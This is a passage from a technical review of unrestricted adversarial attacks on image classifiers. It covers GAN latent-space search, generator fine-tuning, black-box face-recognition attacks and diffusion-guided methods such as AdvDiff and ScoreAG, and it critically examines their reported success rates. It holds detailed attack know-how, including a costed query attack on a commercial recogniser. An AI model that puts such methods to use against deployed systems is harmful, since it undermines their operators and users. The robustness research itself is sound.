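Here $f(y_t\mid\cdot)$ is the victim's confidence in the wrong class, so reducing the loss raises that confidence. The sum keeps $z$ close to a random starting code $z^0$. Each number in the code can move by up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with distance. Without this penalty, every search might end at the same image of each class. The $\lambda_2$ term lowers the loss for images that $c$, the auxiliary classifier from the GAN's training, still assigns to the source class. Song and colleagues hoped that $c$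 would make different mistakes from the victim.

In all the MNIST attacks, however, $\lambda_2$ was zero, so the labels of those digits depended entirely on the GAN and on staying near $z^0$. The auxiliary classifier affected only the attacks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrity faces).

Each run draws a new $z^0$ and takes 100 to 500 gradient steps. The attack keeps the resulting image if the victim classifies it as the target class or, in an untargeted attack, as any wrong class. Otherwise it starts again.

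Small changes to a latent code are enough to fool the victim because the code contains many numbers, and the effects of changing them add up. Song and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation, in which the victim's score changes by roughly $w^\top(z-z^0)$ for some vector of slopes $w$. If a code has 100 numbers with slopes of size 0.2, and the attacker moves each by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the score changes by $100\times0.2\times0.1=2$. Ordinary pixel attacks work for the same reason, since an image contains many pixels.

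The two can also work together. A variant of the attack adds trainable pixel noise to the generated image,

$$g(z,y_s)+\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau),$$

and optimises $\tau$ along with $z$. The $\tanh$ keeps every pixel change below $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets. If the generator simply returned stored test images, this would be close to an ordinary norm-bounded attack. The MNIST limit is hardly small, since Tramèr's team could turn some digits into others within it.

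### What the success rates count

The search keeps an image only if the victim's label differs from the requested one. Song and colleagues then showed each image to five workers, who could choose any label or reject the image. The success rate is the share of these images for which the majority chose the requested label, so it mostly measures label preservation. It isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense, because runs that found no error do not lower it. On real MNIST digits, the same voting procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

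The best-known results concern two certified MNIST classifiers, one from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one from earlier work by Wong and Kolter. With 1,000 images for each digit, the attack's success rates were 86.6% and 88.8%. The rates were above 80% for most digits, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for the digit 1. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so there are probably few ways to alter it that change the classifier's answer but keep it a 1.

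Ordinary PGD can match these rates if its pixel limit is large enough. Song and colleagues raised the limit to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. They then showed people pairs of images, one real and one adversarial, and asked which was adversarial, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People spotted the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The GAN images were more realistic than the heavily altered PGD digits, but people could still usually pick them out.

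The team also ran targeted attacks on three adversarially trained networks, with 100 images for every pair of source and target classes. The CelebA network classified faces as male or female.

| Dataset | GAN search | GAN search with added noise | PGD within a pixel limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 85.2% | 85.0% | 10.4% |
| SVHN | 84.2% | 91.6% | 59.9% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 86.7% | 20.5% |

The table shows that people accept most of the images the search finds, but not how much easier errors are to find than with PGD. The PGD column gives the share of test images on which an untargeted attack succeeded, while the GAN columns give the share of already misclassified images that kept their label. The eightfold difference in the MNIST row therefore can't be read as an eightfold improvement over PGD, and Song and colleagues warn against a direct comparison.

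The attack transferred modestly to other classifiers. The team took the images that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, discarded those that people had labelled differently, and tested other classifiers on the rest. A network with the same architecture but no adversarial training classified 95.1% correctly. Raghunathan's certified network classified 77.1% correctly, compared with 95.8% of ordinary digits. Adding noise made the attack stronger, and the accuracy of Wong and Kolter's network fell from 98.2% to 63.0%. That network was certified only for pixel changes up to 0.1, but the noise could reach 0.3, so the noise alone may explain much of the drop.

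### Why the certificates still hold

The certificates guarantee that pixel attacks with a limit of 0.1 can cause errors on at most 35.0% of MNIST digits for Raghunathan's network and 5.8% for Wong and Kolter's. Success rates near 90% are consistent with these guarantees because each certificate covers only the images within 0.1 of a particular real digit. A generated 5 can differ in slant, thickness and position from every 5 in the dataset, and then no certificate covers it.

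In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) also generated digits with a GAN. They chose ten that looked similar to real digits and compared them with the whole MNIST training set. Even the closest match differed by 0.838 at some pixel, more than eight times the certified limit.

The percentages also have different denominators. A classifier could classify 99% of a GAN's outputs correctly, and a search could still collect 1,000 images from the remaining 1%. If people accepted 888 of them, the success rate would be 88.8%. Song and colleagues rightly conclude that they have not broken the defences, because the errors they found are in a region the defences' guarantees don't cover.

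### Separate inputs for style and noise

A search over one vector $z$ gives the attacker little control over what changes. StyleGAN, a generator for large and realistic images, splits its input into parts. A small network maps $z$ to an intermediate vector $w$, from which each layer of the generator gets its own style variables. In a model of bedrooms, the early layers' styles control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers' styles control the furniture, and the late layers' styles control colours and materials. Each layer also receives an array of random noise, which controls fine detail.

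Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attack the styles $s$ and the noise $\eta$ separately. For an untargeted attack, they choose the class $y_{\min}$ that the victim considers least likely and move the styles towards it:

$$s\leftarrow s-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_sL\big(f(g(s,\eta)),y_{\min}\big).$$

The update for $\eta$ has the same form. It is a PGD step without the projection, since the attack sets no explicit limit and stops when the victim model makes an error. On photographs of scenes and objects, untargeted attacks needed on average only 6.8 steps when changing the styles and 3.7 when changing the noise. The noise changes were hard to see, but style changes could recolour a room, alter a pose or add and remove objects. To start from a real photograph, the team adjusts $s$ and $\eta$ until the generated image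 resembles it.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested 800 images of cars and cats on a classifier with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on those with changed noise and 21.7% on those with changed styles. Here too, the certificate covers only a small $\ell_2$ distance around each image and the changes are much larger, so the team overstates the result by describing it as breaking a certified defence. The loss of accuracy is still serious, since the altered images mostly look natural and people in the team's user study gave nearly all of them the expected label.

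Poursaeed and colleagues argue that small moves in $z$ can cause large and unrealistic changes in Song's attack, which is plausible for the older type of GAN. They also argue that forcing the auxiliary classifier to disagree with the target classifier lowers image quality. This can't explain any faults in the MNIST images, because the auxiliary term had zero weight for them.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search further. The method uses averaged gradients or small trial changes to estimate how strongly each of StyleGAN's style channels affects the classifier, then alters only those with a strong effect. This saves effort, but a channel may have a strong effect because it controls the feature that defines the class.

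### Changing the generator

Dunn and colleagues leave the codes random and retrain the generator. Their loss for an untargeted attack compares the victim's score for the requested class $y$ with its highest score for any other class:

$$l_{\text{adv}}=f(x)_y-\max_{k\ne y}f(x)_k,\qquad x=g(z,y).$$

A negative value means the victim is wrong. Simply adding this term to the usual GAN loss makes training fail. Dunn and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two terms and found that it approached $-1$, so each step that made the images more adversarial also made them less realistic. The cosine for random directions would rarely be more than 0.001 from zero.

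They reduce the conflict in three ways. They start with a GAN that already makes realistic images. They also multiply the two losses after passing each through a function that flattens out once the loss is negative, so the generator gains little by making the classifier more wrong about an image it already misclassifies. Finally, they use the combined loss at only a random fraction of the training steps and the ordinary GAN loss at the rest.

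Against Wong and Kolter's certified network, workers gave the requested label to 80% of the misclassified images. The GAN produced few misclassified images before fine-tuning, and workers gave the requested label to only 66% of those. Fine-tuning therefore greatly increased the number of misclassified images and also raised the share that were valid. The fine-tuned generator makes each new image in one pass, which Dunn and colleagues report is 400 to 2,000 times faster than Song's search. That figure excludes the time for fine-tuning, so the method saves time only when the tester wants many images.

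Their strongest argument for changing the generator comes from repeated adversarial training. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GAN against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled nearly all of them correctly. After thirty rounds, the classifier still mislabelled over 80% of the images from a newly fine-tuned GAN. The same kind of training soon made Song's search fail, because a fixed GAN can produce only a fixed range of images, which the classifier can learn to label correctly.

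The 80% figure relies on the requested labels being correct, since people checked only the images from attacks on fixed classifiers. After 30 rounds, the easiest way left for the generator to produce an "error" may be to draw the wrong digit. The ordinary GAN loss discourages this but does not rule it out. Changing the generator also changes the perturbation set, so each victim classifier is tested on a different set of images. This makes scores harder to compare and leaves no fixed set for a certificate to cover.

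The method also works on ImageNet with BigGAN, a large class-conditional generator. Within 40 training steps, the classifier misclassified more than 99% of the images. The team focused on targeted attacks, which typically needed about 100 steps before 10% of the images were classified as the target class. During these attacks, the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image clarity and variety, typically dropped severely, from 70 to 12. The team did not have people check the ImageNet images, as it had for MNIST.

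*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) trains the victim along with the generator and reports targeted success rates of 92.86% on MNIST and 85.74% on CIFAR-10. The victim is the GAN's own discriminator, and its training loss rewards it for putting generated images in the target class. Because the victim is trained to make these errors, the success rates reveal little about how an independently trained classifier would behave.

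### Searching with labels alone

All the gradient methods above need access to the victim model's weights, but a commercial service may return only its top answer. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) introduces Latent-HSJA, which attacks face recognition under this restriction.

The attacker has a source photograph, say of person A, and wants the system to name person B. An encoder finds StyleGAN codes for a photograph of each. The search starts at B's code, where the system already answers "B", and moves towards A's code for as long as that answer holds:

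$$\min_w\|w-w_A\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f(g(w))=B.$$

It adapts HopSkipJump, an existing attack that perturbs pixels. The attack locates the boundary between the answers by binary search. It then tries many small random moves from that point and averages them, counting a move as positive if the system still answers "B" and negative if not. The average approximates the direction that leads deeper into B's side. After a step in that direction, the attack can approach A again from a better angle.

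The search never leaves images that the system classifies as B, so its success rate is always 100%. The more important result is how closely the final image resembles A, which Na and colleagues measured with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference (lower means more alike). After 1,000 queries against a network that recognises 307 people, the latent attack reached 0.119 and the pixel version 0.287. After 20,000 queries, the pixel version was ahead, at 0.029 against 0.049. The latent search seems to find a plausible face quickly but then matches the details less well.

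These figures make the latent attack look slightly better than it is, because they compare its result with the generator's reconstruction of A instead of A's photograph, which leaves out whatever the inversion lost. The team also used only photographs where the network gave the same answer for the original and the reconstruction. They did not test whether people still recognised A.

With Clarifai's permission, Na and colleagues also ran five attacks on the company's celebrity recogniser, which covers more than 10,000 people. The average LPIPS was 0.125 after about 20,000 queries per attack. They quote a price of a tenth of a cent per query, so each attack would cost about 20 dollars.

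Evolutionary algorithms offer another way to search without gradients. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a method that keeps a population of latent codes for a class-conditional GAN, evaluates them using classifier outputs on the images they generate, and breeds new codes from the best. It counts an image as a successful attack even if the classifier's top two classes merely have similar scores, although such scores would be correct for an image that really is ambiguous.

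### Distorted images

A generator is trained on randomly drawn codes, and its behaviour on codes unlike those is unpredictable. A Gaussian code with 128 numbers has a length close to $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$, and random draws rarely fall more than 2 above or below that. A search that only maximises the victim's loss can easily push the length to 20, far outside the range the generator was trained on. The problem is less visible with StyleGAN, where a style attack adjusts each layer separately and can reach combinations of styles that no single $z$ would produce. Poursaeed and colleagues stop after a few small steps, which limits this, but a few of their style images were still unrecognisable.

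Staying close to a good code does not fully prevent distortion either. Na and colleagues sometimes got unusable faces at a small distance from $w_A$. They also found that optimising a code directly to match a photograph could overfit. The code reproduced the photograph, but an attack starting from it could fail, so they used a trained encoder instead.

The usual remedy is truncation, which moves each StyleGAN code towards the average code $\bar w$:

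$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w),\qquad 0<\psi\le1.$$

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measures how truncation affects adversarial tests. The method blends the latent code of one class with that of a rival class until the classifier changes its prediction. Two people then judged whether each image was still a valid example of the original class. On MNIST, 11 of 25 images passed without truncation and 20 of 25 at $\psi=0.6$. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17, which could be chance with so few images. But variety, measured as the average LPIPS between valid images, fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on MNIST, so truncation loses some of the unusual images that a tester might most want to try.

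### Images that drift into another class

The victim's loss falls fastest when the image really becomes an example of the target class. Nothing in the attack distinguishes this change from a genuine misclassification, except the generator's tendency to keep the requested label. The church with a new tower is one example. In Poursaeed's attacks on the male/female classifier, some women's faces became more masculine and some men lost their beards. Latent-HSJA starts from a picture of the target person, so stopping too early leaves a face that the system identifies correctly.

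Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect drift to be rare. They take a random linear map with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose weights are independent and at most $K$ in size. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average change per output is at most

$$\epsilon Km+4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m(m\log2+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}.$$

A model with fewer inputs and more outputs is less sensitive to small changes in its input. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, so it should be less sensitive than a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores. When the two disagree about an image's label, the classifier is therefore more likely to be wrong.

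Trained networks do not have independent random weights, so this is only suggestive. The human labels support a weaker version of the claim. In Dunn's sample from the GAN before fine-tuning, the classifier was wrong in about two thirds of the disagreements, and in the rest the image did not match the requested label. Even if a GAN draws the wrong digit only once in 100 attempts, a search for misclassified images will pick out those attempts. They are likely to make up a larger share of the search results when the victim classifier is more accurate.

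### Images the generator cannot make

A GAN can leave out whole kinds of image, such as sevens with a crossbar, because training barely penalizes the generator for what it never produces. If crossed sevens are missing, a search of the latent space can't find the classifier's errors on them. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of their generator, discriminator and inverter carefully to avoid this kind of mode collapse, and they note existing doubts about whether GANs learn the full distribution. None of these attacks measures how much of the variety in real images its GAN covers, so a failed search is weak evidence of robustness.

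Inversion reveals part of the gap, because a photograph that no code reproduces lies outside the set. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, respond by keeping the original photograph $x$ and adding only the change that the decoder makes:

$$x'=x+g(z)-g(z_0).$$

Here an autoencoder replaces the GAN, and $z_0$ is its code for $x$. Any detail that the reconstruction $g(z_0)$ loses is still present in $x$. On ImageNet photographs, with 5,000 queries and access to only the top label, the untargeted attack on one standard network reached an LPIPS of 0.017, against 0.143 for the best pixel attack in the comparison.

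Khine and colleagues also say that the method can as much as double the number of dimensions available to the search. They prove that the set of differences between pairs of decoder outputs has at most $2k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the length of the code. This bound is for the case where both codes can vary. In an attack on a given photograph, $z_0$ is fixed, so the possible $x'$ are the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant, and they have at most $k$ dimensions, as before. The gain more likely comes from the restored detail and a better search. A drawback of the method is that $x'$ is no longer an output of the decoder, so one can't argue that it must look realistic because the model produced it.

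## Steering a diffusion model while it generates

A GAN turns a latent code into an image in one pass, so an attacker can choose the code but cannot intervene during generation. A diffusion model takes many denoising steps, and an attacker can adjust the unfinished image after each one. These adjustments use the victim classifier's gradient to move its prediction towards another class, such as a lampshade, while the diffusion model continues to generate the prompted class, such as a mushroom.

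Dai and colleagues define the goal of their method, AdvDiff, as drawing images from the distribution

$$p\big(x\mid y,\;f(x)=y_a\big),$$

where $y$ is the label given to the diffusion model and $y_a$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants from the victim $f$. A victim that never made mistakes would leave nothing to draw. A good one leaves only unusual images of class $y$, so the attack has to steer harder to reach them.

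### The update at each step

AdvDiff needs no new training. Classifier-free guidance with the label $y$ produces the next image $x_{t-1}$ as usual, and AdvDiff then moves it along the victim's gradient:

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}).$$

Here $p_f(y_a\mid\cdot)$ is the victim's probability for the wrong label, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. AdvDiff uses classifier guidance as an attack, with the victim as the classifier and the wrong label as the target. Ho and Salimans had already warned that classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack.

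The update comes from Bayes' rule. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the ordinary denoising step. The probability of a candidate next image $x$, given the wrong label, is

$$p(x\mid x_t,y_a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)p_f(y_a\mid x).$$

There is no simple way to sample from this product, because $p_f$ is a neural network. Dai and colleagues therefore approximate its logarithm near $\mu$ by a straight line with slope $g$, the victim's gradient at $\mu$. The exponent becomes

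$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+(x-\mu)^\top g=-\frac{\|x-\mu-\sigma_t^2g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\sigma_t^2\|g\|^2}{2}.$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so the next image still follows a Gaussian with the same spread, but its centre moves from $\mu$ to $\mu+\sigma_t^2g$. AdvDiff computes the gradient at $x_{t-1}$ instead of $\mu$, which makes little difference if the step is small. The derivation gives $s=1$, and other values make the shift larger or smaller.

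For a single pixel with $\sigma_t=0.1$ and a slope of 5, the shift is $0.1^2\times5=0.05$. With $\sigma_t=0.01$, the same slope moves the pixel by only 0.0005. A common choice is to set $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, which makes $\sigma_t^2$ 200 times larger at the start of generation than at the end under the DDPM schedule. The update then gives the victim's gradient the most weight when the image is almost pure noise.

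The gradient is least useful in the early steps. An ordinary classifier was not trained on such noisy images, so its predictions for them are a poor guide to the finished image. Dai and colleagues found that guidance in these steps had little effect. They suggest training a separate classifier on noisy images, but the attack would then follow that classifier's gradient rather than the victim classifier's. The derivation has the same weakness, because the target distribution depends on the victim's prediction for the finished image, while the formula uses its prediction for the noisy one.

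DDIM sampling adds no noise, so $\sigma_t$ is zero and the update above would vanish. For DDIM, AdvDiff changes the noise prediction instead:

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\tilde\epsilon_t-g_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t},$$

where $\tilde\epsilon_t$ is the prediction with classifier-free guidance and $g_t$ is the gradient of the victim's log-probability for $y_a$ at $x_t$. The sampler removes the predicted noise from the image, so subtracting the gradient from the prediction adds it to the image. The ImageNet experiments use this version with 200 steps.

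### The starting noise

AdvDiff also learns from each finished image. It computes the victim's gradient on $x_0$, adds it to the noise that the image came from, and generates again:

$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0).$$

Here $a$ is another strength setting and $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the total variance of the noise, close to 1. AdvDiff repeats this five times on ImageNet and ten times on MNIST, and keeps an image when the victim model classifies it as $y_a$.

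This correction has a much weaker justification and is better seen as a rule of thumb. Dai and colleagues again use a straight-line approximation around $x_0$, but apply it at $x_T$. Since $x_T$ retains almost no trace of $x_0$, the approximation has to hold all the way from a photograph to random noise. The correction also ignores how a change in the starting noise would alter the finished image. Accounting for that would require a gradient through all the denoising steps. More rounds raised the success rate but lowered image quality, and the step-by-step guidance already succeeded most of the time without them.

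### PGD inside the denoising loop

In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues instead use ordinary PGD at every denoising step. After the model denoises the image, PGD takes up to 25 steps on ImageNet to raise the victim's loss, stopping early if the victim makes an error. An $\ell_2$ limit proportional to $\beta_t$ keeps each change smaller than the noise the model handles at that point, but the total change has no limit. The next denoising step tends to remove anything that looks like noise, so the changes that survive should look like part of the picture.

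The attack can also start from a photograph. It uses Grad-CAM, a method that maps which regions of an image most support a classifier's answer, to make a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1. Each step then combines two images pixel by pixel:

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\hat x_{t-1}.$$

Here $x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with noise added to match step $t-1$, and $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the image after PGD. The mask is meant to keep the main object and let the background change. But Grad-CAM computes the mask from the victim classifier, so it protects whatever that classifier relies on. If the classifier recognises sharks by the water around them, the mask will protect the water and let the shark change.

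On ImageNet, one adversarially trained classifier kept 38.1% accuracy under pixel attacks with a limit of 4/255 but only 0.5% under AdvDiffuser. The average LPIPS distance from the original photographs was 0.05. On CIFAR-10, three of the most robust classifiers available fell from more than 80% under $\ell_2$ attacks to between 9.8% and 11.8%. (The paper labels these figures as success rates, but they only make sense as the accuracy that remained.)

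For new faces, Chen, Gao and colleagues report a 99.1% success rate for AdvDiffuser, compared with 91.1% for Song's GAN search on the same CelebA classifier. Song's paper also reports 91.1%, but for how often people gave the requested label to images that had already fooled the classifier. If Chen, Gao and colleagues took the figure from there, the two rates measure different things. Image quality is better evidence. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a group of images with those of real ones, was 8.4 for AdvDiffuser and 15.6 for the GAN (lower is better).

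### AdvDiff's ImageNet comparison

In experiments from 2023–24, Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with several other attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. AutoAttack combines several strong pixel attacks, here with a limit of 8/255. The GAN search is Song's method with BigGAN as the generator, and DiffAttack edits an existing image through inversion. The purified column gives results after a diffusion model cleans each image before classification. The last column gives the FID of the generator's ordinary images and then of the adversarial ones.

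| Attack | No defence | Purified | Adversarially trained | FID, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 22.2% | 56.2% | 12.3 → 26.5 |
| BigGAN search | 96.8% | 40.1% | 81.5% | 19.3 → 25.4 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 28.9% | 90.6% | 12.3 → 26.8 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 30.6% | 88.4% | 12.3 → 20.5 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 41.6% | 92.4% | 12.3 → 16.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 75.2% | 94.5% | 12.3 → 22.8 |

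Adversarial training stopped nearly half of the pixel attacks but few of the diffusion attacks. Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images, and the comparison doesn't include an error rate for images generated without an attack. Some of the diffusion attacks' 92.4% success rate may therefore come from images the classifier would have misclassified without steering. Such errors can't easily explain why the diffusion attacks succeeded more often than AutoAttack, the pixel attack, because AutoAttack started from images made by the same diffusion model.

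With purification, AdvDiff is barely ahead of the GAN search. The untargeted version, which lowers the victim's probability for the correct label instead of raising that of a chosen wrong one, does much better. It also transfers better. Its images made for ResNet-50 fooled the larger ResNet-152 in 52.0% of cases, compared with 20.5% for ordinary AdvDiff and 32.5% for AutoAttack. However, its image quality is clearly worse.

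Dai and colleagues argue that steering harms a diffusion model's images less than a latent search harms a GAN's. By FID, the harm is the same, since both scores worsened by about a third. AdvDiff's images are better mainly because the diffusion model was better to begin with. The Inception Score fell by about 10% for AdvDiff and 48% for BigGAN, but it is computed from an Inception classifier's outputs, so it penalises images that fool such a classifier. The BigGAN images fooled one 35.3% of the time and AdvDiff's only 14.9%. Precision, which estimates the share of generated images that resemble real ones, is stronger evidence for the claim. It fell from 0.95 to 0.81 for BigGAN and from 0.94 to 0.90 for AdvDiff.

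The AdvDiffuser row needs particular caution because Dai and colleagues wrote their own version of that attack. Their version had an average LPIPS of 0.21, while the original paper reports 0.03 against an undefended ImageNet classifier. The two measurements used different images and settings, but the reimplementation may still make AdvDiffuser look worse than it is.

People checked labels only on MNIST, where 20 participants flagged 42.5% of the GAN images and 10.2% of AdvDiff's as having turned into another digit. This supports the claim that AdvDiff preserves labels better, although one in ten is still a lot for images as simple as digits.

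### Giving the victim a clean image

Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, deal directly with the problem of noisy inputs. Their method, ScoreAG, starts from the probability that the victim will misclassify the finished image. An unfinished image $x_t$ could still lead to many finished ones, so this probability is an average over all of them:

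$$p\big(f(x_0)=y_a\mid x_t\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0\mid x_t}\big[p(f(x_0)=y_a\mid x_0)\big].$$

Computing the average over the clean images that $x_t$ could become would mean finishing the image many times at every step. ScoreAG instead runs the victim classifier on $\hat x_0$, the diffusion model's one-step estimate of the clean image, so the classifier never has to process a noisy image. ScoreAG then backpropagates the gradient from the classifier's output through $\hat x_0$ to $x_t$.

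Early in generation, $\hat x_0$ gives an unreliable gradient. If $x_t$ could become a horse facing either left or right, the estimate may be a blur of both, and the victim model's output on the blur may differ substantially from its average output on the two horses. As the noise falls, the estimate sharpens and the gradient becomes more reliable.

To change an existing photograph $x_{\text{photo}}$, ScoreAG adds a second pull. The guidance at each step is

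$$s_y\nabla_{x_t}\log p\big(f(\hat x_0)=y_a\big)-\frac{s_x}{2}\nabla_{x_t}\|x_{\text{photo}}-\hat x_0\|^2.$$

A larger $s_y$ makes the attack stronger, and a larger $s_x$ keeps the result closer to the photograph. LPIPS can replace the squared distance. The distance has no hard limit.

In one ImageNet example, ScoreAG removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier changed its prediction to hammerhead. The edit changed one pixel value by 188 steps out of 255. A pixel attack allowed changes of that size produced obvious distortions. Generated perturbation sets are meant to allow changes like removing the fish, and the result suggests that the classifier relies on a cue it should not need.

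On CIFAR-10, with $s_y=48$, Kollovieh and colleagues measured a median $\ell_2$ distance from the original images of 1.12 at $s_x=16$ and 0.49 at $s_x=48$. Pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 usually have an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, so about half the images changed at $s_x=48$ fall within that limit. At both settings, the victim model correctly classified fewer than 1% of the changed images.

ScoreAG fools robust classifiers more often than pixel attacks do. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes, accuracy was 39% to 48% under ScoreAG, compared with 68% to 72% under a strong pixel attack.

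### Towards the boundary between two classes

Even with a clean estimate, the guidance may not change the content of the picture. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) reran AdvDiff-style guidance on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. The results looked almost the same as the images the model made without the victim's gradient. AdvDiff's own results also suggest little change, with an average LPIPS of only 0.03.

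Collins and colleagues suggest that this happens because the diffusion model keeps the image close to realistic pictures, while the victim's gradient points to the nearest change that would alter its answer. For an ordinary classifier, a faint pixel pattern is usually enough. The attack then produces a conventional adversarial example on top of a generated picture, and makes little use of the freedom to change shape, setting or style. The timing of the guidance probably contributes too, since in the rerun it acted only during the last fifth of the noise levels, when the layout is already settled.

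NatADiff is designed to produce errors more like those that occur without an attacker. Such errors appear in ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers mislabel, often because something in the scene suggests another class. For example, a classifier labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow. The method therefore steers generation toward images that include features of the wrong class.

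It does so partly through the text prompt. For a burger that the victim should call a banana, the model predicts the noise with no prompt, with "burger", and with "banana and burger". Writing $y$ for the burger prompt and $y\cap y_a$ for the joint one, the combined prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+w(1-\lambda)\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]+w\lambda\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y\cap y_a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big].$$

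The experiments use $w=7.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, so the burger prompt has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt 1.5.

NatADiff still uses the victim's gradient, with changes meant to keep it from producing pixel patterns. It feeds the victim rotated, cropped and otherwise transformed copies of the estimated clean image, averages the outputs, and scales the gradient to a fixed length. A faint pattern that works in one position usually fails in another, so averaging favours features that survive the transformations. During part of the process, the method also repeatedly adds noise back and denoises again so that the model can repair damage from the guidance.

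Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per setting, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, or stand-in model, that supplies the gradient. They tested the images on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. The target class was either random or the one whose name was closest in meaning to that of the true class.

| Method and target | Average success, nine models | Success on ViT-H | FID to ImageNet-A |
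|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvDiff-style, random | 39.0% | 25.8% | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff-style, similar | 45.7% | 29.7% | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random | 56.8% | 36.8% | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar | 68.2% | 45.3% | 95.9 |

NatADiff transfers better, even to ViT-H, a large transformer that was the hardest of the nine to fool. Without the joint prompt ($\lambda=0$), the random-target version still averaged 52.1%, so the prompt seems to account for under 5 of the nearly 18 points gained over AdvDiff-style guidance. The rest comes from the other changes, including starting guidance much earlier.

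The rates probably include many errors that the attack didn't cause. When ViT-H supplied the gradient, AdvDiff-style images with random targets fooled each of the other eight classifiers between 32% and 36% of the time. Such similar rates across very different networks suggest that Stable Diffusion, given only the name of an ImageNet class, often drew something else. The study reports a 5.7% error rate for real photographs but doesn't report one for unguided generated images, which would be the right baseline.

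With random targets, NatADiff's images are closer to ImageNet-A than those of AdvDiff-style guidance for all three surrogates in the study. With similar targets, they are further away for two of the three, so the version that transfers best from ResNet-50 is not the one that most resembles natural errors. A low distance is weak evidence that the errors have the same cause, since DiffAttack's images had a distance of 76.8 even though it doesn't try to mix classes. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the photographs DiffAttack started from, but those photographs had a distance of 94.7 before the attack.

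When the target is a similar class, the misclassification can also be less serious and harder for people to confirm. For example, the class closest to one dog breed is often another breed.

### Steering without the victim's gradient

The methods so far need gradients from the victim or a surrogate. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that the victim returns. The attack inverts a photograph part of the way back to noise, then denoises it over five steps. Before and after each step, it makes small random changes to the latent array, decodes the results and queries the victim with them. It estimates the gradient by comparing the returned probabilities.

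The diffusion model's condition offers a further way to steer. One version adds a pull towards the runner-up, the class that the victim currently considers most likely apart from the correct one:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+w\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]+s\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c_a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big].$$

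Here $c$ is the prompt for the correct class and $c_a$ is the prompt for the runner-up. Finding the runner-up takes one query per step, and the diffusion model supplies the direction. Another version keeps the original prompt but searches for a small change to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. At each step, it tries 60 random changes, measures how each affects the victim's probability for the wrong class, and moves every number in the embedding slightly in the direction that raises this probability.

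Across eleven classifiers, average accuracy fell from 89.4% on the original photographs to 21.3% when the attack used 360 queries per image without steering through the condition. With 720 queries it fell to 12.1%, and strong runner-up guidance lowered it to 6.1%. The best attack that relied on transfer from a surrogate reduced it to 17.7%.

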